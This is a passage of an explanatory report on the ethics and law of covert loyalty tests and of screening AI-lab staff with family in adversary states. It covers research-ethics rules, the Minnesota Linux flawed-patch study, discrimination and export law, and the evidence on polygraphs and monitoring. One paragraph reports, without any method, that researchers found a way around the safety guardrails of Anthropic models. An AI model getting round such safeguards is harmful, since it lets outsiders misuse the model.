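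The main legal rules on research ethics in the United States are in the Common Rule, which federal agencies first published in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it protects people mainly through institutional review boards, committees that examine studies before they start. A board needs at least five members, including one who isn't a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution.

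Researchers normally need each person's informed consent. Cal State San Marcos' *Waiver Regulations* sets out the four conditions on which a board could waive it under the version in force until 2018:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
- Where appropriate, participants learn more afterwards.

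The current rule keeps these conditions and adds that researchers may use identifiable information only if they could not practicably do the study without it. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that the regulations make no provision for deception in studies that pose more than minimal risk.

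Adults can also agree in advance to be misled. For brief, harmless experiments, the current rule lets researchers tell people that they will not know the study's purpose or will be misled about it. Researchers cannot use this shorter route if they have reason to think people will find the experience offensive or embarrassing.

A fake recruiter deceives people more thoroughly than most experiments do, because an engineer who answers one doesn't know that there is a test. A volunteer in a psychology laboratory usually knows she is in a study, even if she is wrong about its purpose. *When Scientists Deceive* (2021) lists the existence of a study among the things that investigators sometimes hide.

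Computer security research has its own ethics guidance, *The Menlo Report* (2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, to studies of information technology. An experiment on the people who maintain Linux, the free operating system, later became a test of how well security researchers followed the Menlo Report.

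### The flawed Linux patches

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws into Linux by hiding them in small corrections that looked helpful. Linux maintainers review every proposed change, or patch, before accepting it. The researchers wrote to them from anonymous Gmail accounts without telling them about the experiment. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), they sent four patches, one of them sound, between 9 and 21 August 2020. The maintainers accepted none of the three flawed patches.

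IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted the resulting paper, which reviewers rated among the top 5 percent of submissions. According to IEEE S&P (2021), one reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but the reviewers never properly discussed it. When Wu and Lu publicised the paper on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected. The conference's chairs asked Wu and Lu to consult their university's review board. The board decided that the work was not human-subjects research and so fell outside its authority, and the conference kept the paper.

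In April 2021 patches from an unrelated project by the same group revived the dispute, and Linux's leaders banned the whole university from contributing (Times Higher Education, *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021). The conference's full programme committee then reread the documents and found that the researchers had given the board too little detail, had not debriefed the maintainers, and had risked putting real flaws into critical software. The committee concluded that the study had not followed the Menlo Report. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on a retraction.

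The Minnesota board found only that it had no authority over the experiment, not that the experiment was ethical, and the conference treated that as enough. A lab could get a similar letter by telling a board that it was studying its reporting system rather than its engineers. Michael Oakes, who was about to become the university's interim head of research, told Times Higher Education that oversight of such experiments belonged with the computer science department, though he agreed that the researchers should have asked permission. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the chief Linux maintainers, was unhappy to learn only afterwards that he had been "researched on".

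The deception also produced little knowledge. The maintainers turned down the flawed patches for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the flaws, and the committee found no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims. Under section 8.07, a test too small to answer its question cannot justify deception. Many of the tests a single lab could run on its own staff would also be too small.

Security conferences have since become stricter. IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a review board had approved it. USENIX Security (2023) accepted one paper with a warning that the conference did not endorse attacks on live systems without informed consent.

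### Three tests before a review board

Suppose a lab asks an independent board to judge three tests of 200 randomly chosen employees. In the first, a tester posing as an academic emails them harmless questions about their research and stops after a week. In the second, a fake firm offers them $300 for an hour of advice about the AI industry. In the third, a stranger threatens to hurt an employee's father unless she sends a file. In all three, an outside firm keeps the employees' names and gives the lab only totals. The table's verdicts are one reading of the rules, and a real board might disagree with the middle column.

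| | Questions from a fake academic | $300 consulting offer | Threat against a father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could an honest method do the job? | No, an announced exercise can't show whether people report | Partly, since a survey can show whether staff know the rules | Mostly, since an exercise can show whether the lab could help her |
| Likely distress | Slight | Embarrassment for some who accept | Severe |
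| Risk beyond daily life | None, if names stay with the firm | Some, if a name leaks | Great |
| Staff know nothing in advance | Borderline | Fails | Fails |
| Staff have agreed to be misled at some point | Passes | Passes on conditions | Fails |

Section 8.05 of the psychologists' code can support the fake academic test. It lets psychologists study job or organisational effectiveness in a workplace without consent if they protect confidentiality, expect no distress and put nobody's employability at risk. Researchers already get emails from strangers, so the test adds little to the risks they face in an ordinary week. But a board applying the Common Rule would also ask whether the lab could practicably run the test with some form of consent. Phishing tests have caught many employees who knew that fake emails might come, so the lab would struggle to explain why it couldn't announce this test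 too.

The consulting offer is harder to judge. An engineer who accepts may have broken her contract, and she learns in the debriefing that the spy she agreed to work for was fictional. Because the testers can expect some people to be embarrassed, they probably can't use the shorter route for agreed deception, and the board would have to examine the whole plan. It might approve the test if staff had agreed in general terms, the tester never asked for a secret or raised the fee, and the firm destroyed the names soon afterwards.

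General consent given beforehand doesn't make the staged threat permissible. Section 8.07 has no exception for people who have agreed to be deceived, and no board could call the risk minimal. The engineer's father hasn't consented at all. In the Linux case, the programme committee quoted a passage of *The Menlo Report* about people who are not the direct subjects of research but may still have a right to autonomy, and the father is one of them.

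The rules ban deceiving people about distressing research, so a test that was honest with them could pass. A volunteer could agree to take a frightening call on a set date, read an outline of it first and hang up at any time. Like a tabletop exercise, this would test how the hotline works but not whether a frightened engineer would use it.

### Debriefing and withdrawal

The psychologists' code lets testers delay debriefing until they have finished collecting data. To keep early debriefings from giving the test away, a lab could contact everybody in the same week and explain the test the week after. It could not do this with the slow approaches that real recruiters use. Such a test might deceive an engineer for six months while she exchanges friendly messages with an invented academic, and she may come to like him. Debriefing her would not restore the friendship or the time she spent writing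 to him.

Letting employees withdraw their data can make the totals inaccurate. Suppose 60 of the 200 employees told the fake academic something about unpublished work, and half of those 60 then withdraw their data. The firm's remaining data would show that 30 of 170 employees disclosed something, or 18 percent, when the true figure was 30 percent. Employees who disclosed nothing have little reason to withdraw, so the result will usually understate the disclosure rate. The firm can limit this problem by also reporting that 30 people withdrew. The lab then knows that the true figure is between 15 percent, if none of those who withdrew had disclosed anything, and 30 percent, if all of them had.

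Confidentiality is a more serious problem. If an engineer offered to sell the fake academic a secret, a researcher would normally protect her name, but a security chief would want it immediately. The lab can't promise staff that nothing they do in a test will affect their jobs if it also intends to investigate anyone who offers to sell secrets. The psychologists' code requires researchers to explain the limits of confidentiality when they ask for consent, so the lab could tell staff in advance that the firm will pass on the name of anyone who makes such an offer. But the lab then can't use section 8.05 to skip consent, because the test puts somebody's employability at risk.

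### Whether staff can refuse

The Common Rule has long required researchers to seek consent in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence" (HHS, *General requirements for informed consent*, 2022). This is hard with employees because the person asking also pays them. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may feel that refusing a loyalty test would make her look disloyal. Psychologists who study their own subordinates must protect them from any penalty for refusing, and the lab could do something similar by having staff send refusals to the outside firm. But the firm would then hold a list of people who refused, and a manager might treat them as suspects.

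The results would also describe only the people who agreed. Someone hiding a real contact with a foreign service has a reason to refuse, but so does someone who dislikes being lied to, and the firm can't tell them apart.

When they withdrew their paper, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that researchers should get community leaders to approve the goals and methods of a study beforehand. This advice doesn't transfer easily to a lab, where the leaders are the people who ordered the test. The nearest equivalent would be representatives whom the staff choose, such as a German works council or a small elected panel in California, who could veto parts of the script. Linux's volunteer community could also ban the university, whereas an engineer who objects to her employer's tests can only complain or leave.

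### Whether a warning spoils the test

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches", the researchers' term for patches that hid a flaw. Their worry was reasonable, but they could have agreed with the Linux leadership that flawed patches might arrive sometime in the following year, and kept the dates and the senders' names to themselves.

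Staff who know that fake recruiters may write to them will probably report more strangers. That would distort the results of a one-off experiment. But if a lab plans to keep running and announcing the programme, its staff will continue to be wary, so the measured reporting rate is the relevant one for its workforce. The lab would mislead people only if it applied the figure to staff who had never been warned, such as a contractor's employees.

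### Research or audit

Employers can object that these rules don't fit tests of their staff. A company doesn't ask for consent before it audits an expense claim, and if staff have a duty to report approaches, checking whether they do is also an audit. The psychologists' code gives this objection some support. Lowman and Cooper (2025), in *Toward More Complex Ethical Models*, point out that the code grew mostly out of services to individuals and first referred to organisations as clients in 2002. The code also accepts implied consent for some routine testing in organisations.

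Like the comparison with phishing drills under British privacy law, the audit argument works for group totals but not for judging individuals. Auditors can check an expense claim against a receipt, but a lab has nothing to check an employee's answer to a fake recruiter against. Psychologists who assess individuals are supposed to use tests validated for people like those being tested, or else describe the limits of the results. Nobody has established that responses to a fake recruiter can predict who will betray an employer.

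US law mostly lets a lab choose whether to apply research-ethics rules to tests of its own staff. The Common Rule, set out in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, and defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It does not cover a lab that tests its own staff with its own money and for its own use. It might cover several labs that pooled their results in a federally funded study, although it excludes operational activities that agencies authorise for intelligence and national security. Some institutions have voluntarily applied the rule to research without federal money by ticking a box on a government form. In June 2025 the responsible federal office announced that it planned to remove the box, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*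 (2026).

A lab that wants to be bound by such rules would therefore have to adopt them by contract. It could write into its staff handbook that no covert test may start until an outside board has approved the full script, and that any employee may ask the board afterwards what the testers did with her answers. It should give the board more detail than Wu and Lu gave theirs, and before anyone sends a message.

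## Whether staff with family in adversary states can be screened without discrimination

An outside board reviewing a lab's covert tests would also have to ask how the lab chose whom to test. Drawing names at random treats everyone alike, but a foreign state can threaten an engineer's father only if it can reach him. To find the staff most exposed to this kind of pressure, a lab has to look for people with relatives in China, Russia, Iran or a similar state. These people have done nothing wrong and can't give up their relatives, and most of them were born in those countries or have parents who were.

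Random selection also doesn't prevent discrimination if the script is plausible only to people of a particular origin. A tester might send 200 randomly chosen engineers a message from a supposed classmate at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most would dismiss it as a mistake, so in practice the lab would be testing only its Chinese-educated staff.

### How many people this concerns

The labs don't publish figures on where their staff come from, so estimates rely on studies of researchers who publish. Just Security's article on vetting foreign staff cites two such studies, one of which holds up well. In that study, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The most common places of origin were China, with 50 researchers, and India, with 14. Of the foreign-born or foreign-educated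 group, 87 percent still had a post at an American institution in September 2022. But many of the people CSET counted worked at universities, and the mix of origins among a lab's staff may be different.

The other set of figures is much less reliable. Just Security credits MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, with finding that 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers now work in the United States. The same numbers appear on a website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled Version 3.0, but its connection to MacroPolo is unclear. They conflict with MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which put China's share of top-tier researchers at 47 percent in 2022, up from 29 percent in 2019. The 72 percent figure looks even less plausible, because City AM's *China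 overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing data from The Economist, reports that nearly 70 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025.

VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* explains that MacroPolo's figure of 38 percent is the share of top researchers working in the United States in 2022 who had Chinese first degrees, compared with 37 percent who had American ones. This is the more useful number for an American lab.

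None of these studies counted relatives. They also treat the country of someone's first degree as their country of origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out that this method would count Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora, as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley, even though he grew up in China. It would also count a Beijing graduate as Chinese even if their whole family had since moved to Toronto. The share of lab researchers with close family in an adversary state is therefore unknown, though it is probably large.

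### Pressure to restrict foreign staff

Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine AI companies on 29 April 2026 about Chinese espionage. They asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employs, how many of them have privileged access to model weights, and which roles it considers too sensitive for them to hold (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). According to an April 2025 report that the senators cited as evidence of the threat, China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and people with family or financial ties to the mainland are particularly open to pressure.

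The senators' questions don't match this evidence. A count of Chinese nationals would leave out a naturalised American with a brother in Chengdu, who has the exposure the 2025 report describes, but include a Chinese national with no family left in China. A lab would also need a lawyer's help to answer the question about closed roles, since an engineer could later use a written list of jobs barred to Chinese nationals as evidence of discrimination.

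Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, has called for mandatory background checks and possibly for hiring restrictions like those in the aerospace industry. He told a podcast host that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, which reports no evidence for the figure. Even if he is right, his estimate gives no indication of the spies' nationality.

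The Commerce Department went further than either the senators or Coxon, though apparently for a different reason. Its letter of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for everyone, required a licence even for the company's own foreign employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter reportedly followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails. The concern was that outsiders could use the models to find software flaws and write attacks, and nobody had publicly accused an Anthropic employee of anything.

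The department relied partly on a rule against diverting technology to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Yet the letter covered every foreign person, so a Canadian engineer lost access along with a Chinese one. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule unprecedented. On 26 June, four days before the department withdrew the controls, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the June letter or needed to. In August, Democratic senators complained about the process and the undisclosed security concern behind it in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

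The episode lasted 18 days and concerned two models, but it gave labs a practical reason to know which employees are foreign nationals. Just Security adds that, according to The Information, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI.

### What American discrimination law allows

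Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people worse in hiring, dismissal or working conditions because of their national origin. It also forbids them to "limit, segregate, or classify" staff by origin in a way that harms their opportunities. An employee can win by showing that origin was one of several motives. A lab that sent fake recruiters only to its Chinese-born engineers, and then moved those who did badly to less sensitive work, would have a very weak legal defense.

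Title VII's national-security exception is narrow. An employer may refuse to hire someone, or may dismiss them, if the job is subject to a security requirement under a federal statute or executive order and the person hasn't met it. A defence contractor can therefore turn away an applicant who fails to get the clearance a post requires. A lab's own rule about relatives abroad isn't a federal requirement. The government's offer to help labs vet staff probably doesn't create one either, because labs can refuse it. The exception also covers only hiring and dismissal, so it wouldn't obviously protect a lab that singled people out for covert tests.

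Suppose a lab asks everyone who can access the model weights whether they have close relatives in China, and moves those who say yes to other work. Everyone gets the same question, but the policy mainly affects staff of Chinese origin, which is known as disparate impact under Title VII. The lab would have to show that the policy is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and it could still lose if it had refused a less harmful alternative. Requiring two people to be present whenever anyone opens the weights might well be such an alternative, since it protects the weights without moving anybody to other work. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, but employees can still sue.

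In 1973 the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not in itself stop an employer from preferring American citizens. In 1986 Congress passed section 1324b of Title 8, which forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment and dismissal. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most recent permanent residents, but not people on ordinary work visas. It also permits discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Visa holders may still have a claim in California, where the federal appeals court has interpreted a much older civil rights law as forbidding private employers to discriminate by citizenship.

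These rules can push a cautious lab towards excluding more people. A lab that rejects every applicant who needs a visa can say it is choosing by citizenship status, while one that rejects Chinese visa holders and hires Canadian ones looks much more like it is choosing by national origin. Yet with the broader exclusion, the lab loses far more talent for a reason less related to the threat.

Some employers have wrongly assumed that export law required them to discriminate. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet, explains that the two main sets of export rules contain no hiring requirements. Employers should check immigration status for export purposes only when a job involves controlled items, tell the worker why, and keep the check separate from the form that proves permission to work. In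 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to consider refugees and people granted asylum for almost four years because it wrongly believed export law barred them. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint in February 2025 at the government's request, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*, so no judge decided whether the company had broken the law. The case makes the aerospace industry a doubtful model for the hiring rules Coxon has in mind.

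The current administration may be less inclined to bring such cases, but workers can sue under section 1324b themselves and recover their lawyers' fees if they win, as Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* notes.

### Export rules and the family they overlook

Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Chinese engineer on a work visa needs to see a controlled technique, her employer must apply for a licence in her name and keep her away from the work while the application is pending. Exemptions cover nationals of some partner countries but not Chinese nationals. For military technology, the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that labs may have to keep them out of some evaluations,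 such as tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model.

The rule treats permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum as Americans. It doesn't take relatives into account, so it is a poor guide to who might face pressure through a parent.

Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on military exports, comes closer. It applies to foreign companies that receive American defence technology, not to labs in California, but Just Security offers it as a model. A company can meet the rule by screening its employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, such as regular travel, a home, a salary or business relationships there. The section, titled *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*, states that nationality does not in itself prohibit access.

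Family ties can still count because the listed contacts include continuing contact with a restricted country's nationals. Read literally, that covers an engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday. For the countries the rule treats most strictly, such as China and Iran, the regulation presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Nationality also matters because another part of the regulation exempts people from this screening if they are citizens only of NATO countries, EU countries or a few others. A lab that borrowed the test would judge people partly by conduct, but it would often flag the same employees as a lab that screened by nationality.

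The table applies the rules to five hypothetical engineers. The contacts column assumes a lab has adopted the military-export test for its own use.

| Engineer | Counted by the senators as a Chinese national | Needs a licence to see controlled technology | Has "substantive contacts" | Has a relative within a state's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa who phones her parents in Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
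| Chinese citizen on a work visa whose whole family lives in Canada | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chinese citizen with a green card who phones her parents in Shanghai | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naturalised American who phones his brother in Chengdu | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| American born in Ohio who often speaks to his wife's parents in Tehran | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The contacts test does best on these five, but it measures how often people phone home, not how vulnerable their relatives are. An engineer who hasn't spoken to her father for years would pass, even though someone could still coerce her by threatening his life. Staff who learned that weekly calls counted against them might call less or hide the calls, and hiding them would make staff easier to blackmail.

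### What origin-based suspicion did before

The United States has tried putting scientists with ties to China under special scrutiny. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and counted the case against Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who had pursued GE's engine secrets, among its successes. But prosecutors also charged a number of university researchers, often for failing to declare Chinese posts or funding rather than for passing on secrets. They charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to agree on a verdict.

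Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the programme in February 2022. He maintained that genuine security concerns had driven its cases, but accepted that grouping them under one country's name had encouraged the belief that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

A lab's own security team resembles the Commerce Department's Investigations and Threat Management Service, which investigated the department's own employees. In 2021 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that the unit's agents had secretly searched offices and had concentrated on parts of the department with many Asian American employees. The department announced later that year that it would close the unit. Its agents had also questioned Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born government hydrologist. Prosecutors charged her in 2014 but dropped all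 the charges before trial, and she settled with the department in 2022.

These cases show that a tie to China is easy to find and hard to interpret. Gang Chen's links with Chinese institutions were much like those that many academics have with foreign universities. A lab's security team would have the same trouble interpreting an engineer's phone calls home, and unlike prosecutors it would never have to prove its suspicions to a jury. Scrutiny by origin can still catch spies, since investigators who look mainly at one group will find some of the offenders in it, and nobody can say how many thefts it has discouraged.

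### Screening by nationality or by access

An article in Just Security favours scaling vetting to what each employee can access. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run evaluations of dangerous capabilities would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through a process like that for a government clearance, which considers foreign influence, divided loyalties and financial trouble. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for labs scales its checks in much the same way.

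The strongest case for screening by nationality is based on probability. Suppose 60 people at a lab can reach the weights, 12 of them are Chinese nationals, and in any year each of the 12 has a 1 percent chance of giving in to pressure from a foreign state, while each of the other 48 has a 0.1 percent chance. The expected number of people who give in each year is 0.12 among the 12 and about 0.05 among the 48. A lab that screened only the Chinese nationals would cover about 71 percent of the risk by examining a fifth of the people with access. It would also already have the information it needs, because the deemed-export rule requires it to know who is a foreign national, whereas asking about relatives depends on honest answers and intrudes on people's families.

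The tenfold difference is made up, and nobody has measured the real one. Even if it were right, there is about an 89 percent chance that none of the 12 would give in during the year, so a lab that barred them all would usually have removed 12 innocent people. It would also have missed the naturalised American with a brother in Chengdu, and any citizen willing to spy for money. The spies Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes were both American citizens, so a nationality rule would not have stopped either of them.

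Vetting all 60 would require 48 more interviews, a trivial effort compared with the value of the weights. The lab would learn everything it could from a nationality screen, and also find debts, grievances and relatives that nationality doesn't reveal. Even someone who cares only about security therefore has a good reason to prefer screening by access.

Screening staff by their access to secrets rather than their nationality works less well if the lab hasn't limited who can see what. Most of a research department may know the training methods, and vetting 1,000 people to clearance standard would take years, so managers would be tempted to start with the foreign nationals. Dividing secrets into compartments makes fairer screening practical, as well as making theft harder.

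Excluding foreign researchers also has a security downside. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. An engineer whom a lab turns away may take her skills to a rival in Beijing. Advocates of restriction can answer that, if hired, she might later have taken the lab's secrets there too, but for most applicants that is only a possibility, while a lab that rejects them is certain to lose their skills.

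Under access-based vetting, a lab still has to ask the people with the most sensitive access about their relatives, and some will answer that their parents live in Shanghai. Whether the screening discriminates depends largely on how the lab responds. If it removes them, it is again excluding people by origin, and engineers asked later will leave the question blank. It could instead keep them in their jobs under the same two-person rule as all their colleagues, and give each of them a named person to call if a stranger mentions their parents.

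## What covert loyalty tests do to trust, retention and whistleblowing

An engineer will call that named person only if she trusts them. A lab that sends her fake recruiters may lose some of that trust, though nobody appears to have measured this in an AI lab. The closest precedent is the lie-detector testing that the US Department of Energy imposed on its nuclear-weapons scientists from 1999. Those tests were done openly, but they also checked the loyalty of highly trained people whom nobody suspected.

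### Polygraphs at the weapons laboratories

In 1998 American intelligence found signs that China had stolen weapons secrets from the Department of Energy's laboratories, and suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, who worked at Los Alamos. The department had previously used the polygraph only to investigate particular incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that in March 1999 the department began screening about 800 people in high-risk programmes, asking them about espionage, sabotage, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. That autumn Congress made the tests compulsory and extended them to 13,000 people. In December the Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, replied that testing 800 would be enough.

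Congress expanded the programme again the next year to cover up to 5,000 more employees, according to the American Institute of Physics' *New Law Raises Concern About Morale at Weapons Laboratories* (2000). The new law let the secretary waive the test for some people, but forbade him to consider "the need to maintain the scientific vitality of the laboratory" when doing so. President Clinton signed the law but objected that this vitality was essential to national security.

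Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists warned at a public hearing that testing employees against their will could damage the security it was meant to protect (Aftergood (1999), in *Statement of Steven Aftergood on the proposed DOE Polygraph Examination Regulation*). The best evidence that he was right is in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000), by two congressional staff members and Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. The report supported the polygraph as an essential part of counterintelligence, but found that the Department of Energy had failed to win "even a modicum of acceptance" for it in the laboratories.

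Employees at Lawrence Livermore wore buttons urging colleagues to say no to the polygraph. One employee told the panel, "You trusted me to win the Cold War, now you don't?" Staff were also angry that the rules exempted presidential appointees, though the department later dropped that exemption. The polygraph was such a visible part of the counterintelligence effort that resentment of it spread to the rest. This result should worry an AI lab most, since its security team depends on staff to report strange messages.

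The evidence on recruitment and retention is weaker. Several people told the panel that many scientists would quit, and one said, "The stock options of Silicon Valley beckon," but the panel did not count any resignations. A senior energy official answered that the labs already struggled to hire scientists in that economy, so the polygraph would make little difference. There were also other reasons for low morale. At a meeting in October 2000, the chief scientist of the agency that ran the laboratories listed a forest fire, budget uncertainty and confusion about their mission among Los Alamos's troubles.

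The department had also handled the programme badly. It did not ask laboratory managers whom to test, and it kept changing its policy, so some of the anger might have been avoidable.

In 2003 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening employees. The Department of Energy first decided to keep its programme, but reversed that decision after criticism in Congress. A 2006 rule ended routine screening and limited tests mainly to people with a specific trigger, such as signs of an unreported foreign relationship. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007, compared with more than 20,000 under the earlier plan. It kept some random tests, partly because the National Academies had found that random testing probably deters people better than predictable testing. The department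 changed course mainly because of doubts about accuracy, so the change does not show how much the programme had harmed morale.

### What resignations would cost a lab

AI researchers can often find another well-paid job nearby, and those who resign take what they know with them. Suppose 500 people at a lab have access to valuable secrets, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being recruited by a foreign service in a given year. The lab should expect half a recruitment a year. If covert tests halved that risk, they would prevent a quarter of a recruitment a year. If the tests also drove 1 percent of the staff with access to leave, five more people would take secrets with them. The programme would then do more harm than good if the average leaver gave away more than a twentieth as much as a recruited employee would.

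Most leavers would join an American competitor, and many would respect their confidentiality agreements, so the harm per leaver may be much smaller than that. But the example shows that when recruitment is rare, a few resignations could cancel the benefit of testing. A lab that runs covert tests should therefore record how many people leave and ask them why.

### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring, such as software that logs what employees do on their computers, much more than covert loyalty tests. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to steal office equipment, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. To find out whether monitoring caused this, the researchers gave another 200 employees a series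 of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. That half cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues attribute this to how monitored people assigned responsibility. They were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for how they behaved. The effect was weaker when the administrator treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward. The source is a summary for managers and does not give the size of the effects.

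A larger pool of studies suggests that the effect is small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 11 samples totalling 2,815 people and found a correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and misconduct at work, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all employees were monitored and half broke some rule, that correlation would mean that about 54.5 percent of the monitored employees broke a rule, compared with 45.5 percent of the others. Monitoring was also associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11), and had no measurable relationship with performance.

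Results also varied considerably across the 11 samples. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimated, monitoring would be associated with less misconduct in nearly three out of ten workplaces. Nearly all the data on misconduct came from outside laboratory experiments, in settings where employers may have started monitoring because staff were already breaking rules.

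Monitoring can also keep people honest. In a field study described in the MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, a company made its checks on telephone fundraisers look laxer than they were. Cheating rose, although many callers did not cheat more.

These findings are at best a rough guide to how a fake recruiter would affect AI researchers. Many of the field studies took place in call centres, where managers can count every call, and the average participant was about 29. Monitoring is also constant, whereas an engineer might meet one fake recruiter in several years. But a fake recruiter may pretend to be the engineer's friend, which monitoring software does not do.

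How much an employer tells its staff about monitoring seems to matter more than whether it monitors them. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that more openness went with better attitudes to work (0.24) and a stronger sense that the organisation supported its staff (0.37). More invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17). There were too few studies to tell whether openness reduces stress.

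### Support as a defence against insiders

Some security researchers think employers should put more effort into giving staff reasons to be loyal. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016), a technical report from Carnegie Mellon University, makes this case. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes the measures in more detail, including fair pay, flexible hours, help with personal problems and constructive supervision. The theory is that people who feel their employer values them are less likely to become disgruntled, and disgruntlement is often a cause of sabotage, theft and espionage.

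There is little evidence on how covert loyalty tests affect staff. *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction* warns that relying too heavily on control and punishment can make insider threats worse, but bases its model on three incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. Supporting staff would do little about a planted employee, who joins the lab to steal from it. It is most relevant to coerced staff, who have to trust the lab before they will ask it for help.

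### Staff as a check on the labs

Outsiders often learn about dangers inside an AI lab only because an employee tells them. The five people who described OpenAI's shared code repository to Reuters said staff had been complaining to the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of them concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic, The Indian Express reported. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company and took details about its GPT-4 model.

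OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024. He has said the company had earlier reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. It says it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. People who feel ignored may give a one-sided account, but outside researchers did get into the shared repository in July 2026.

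An employee who discusses a lab's weaknesses with a stranger may be a spy's source or may be trying to get the weaknesses fixed. A covert test that counts every disclosure as a failure can't distinguish between the two.

### What whistleblower law protects

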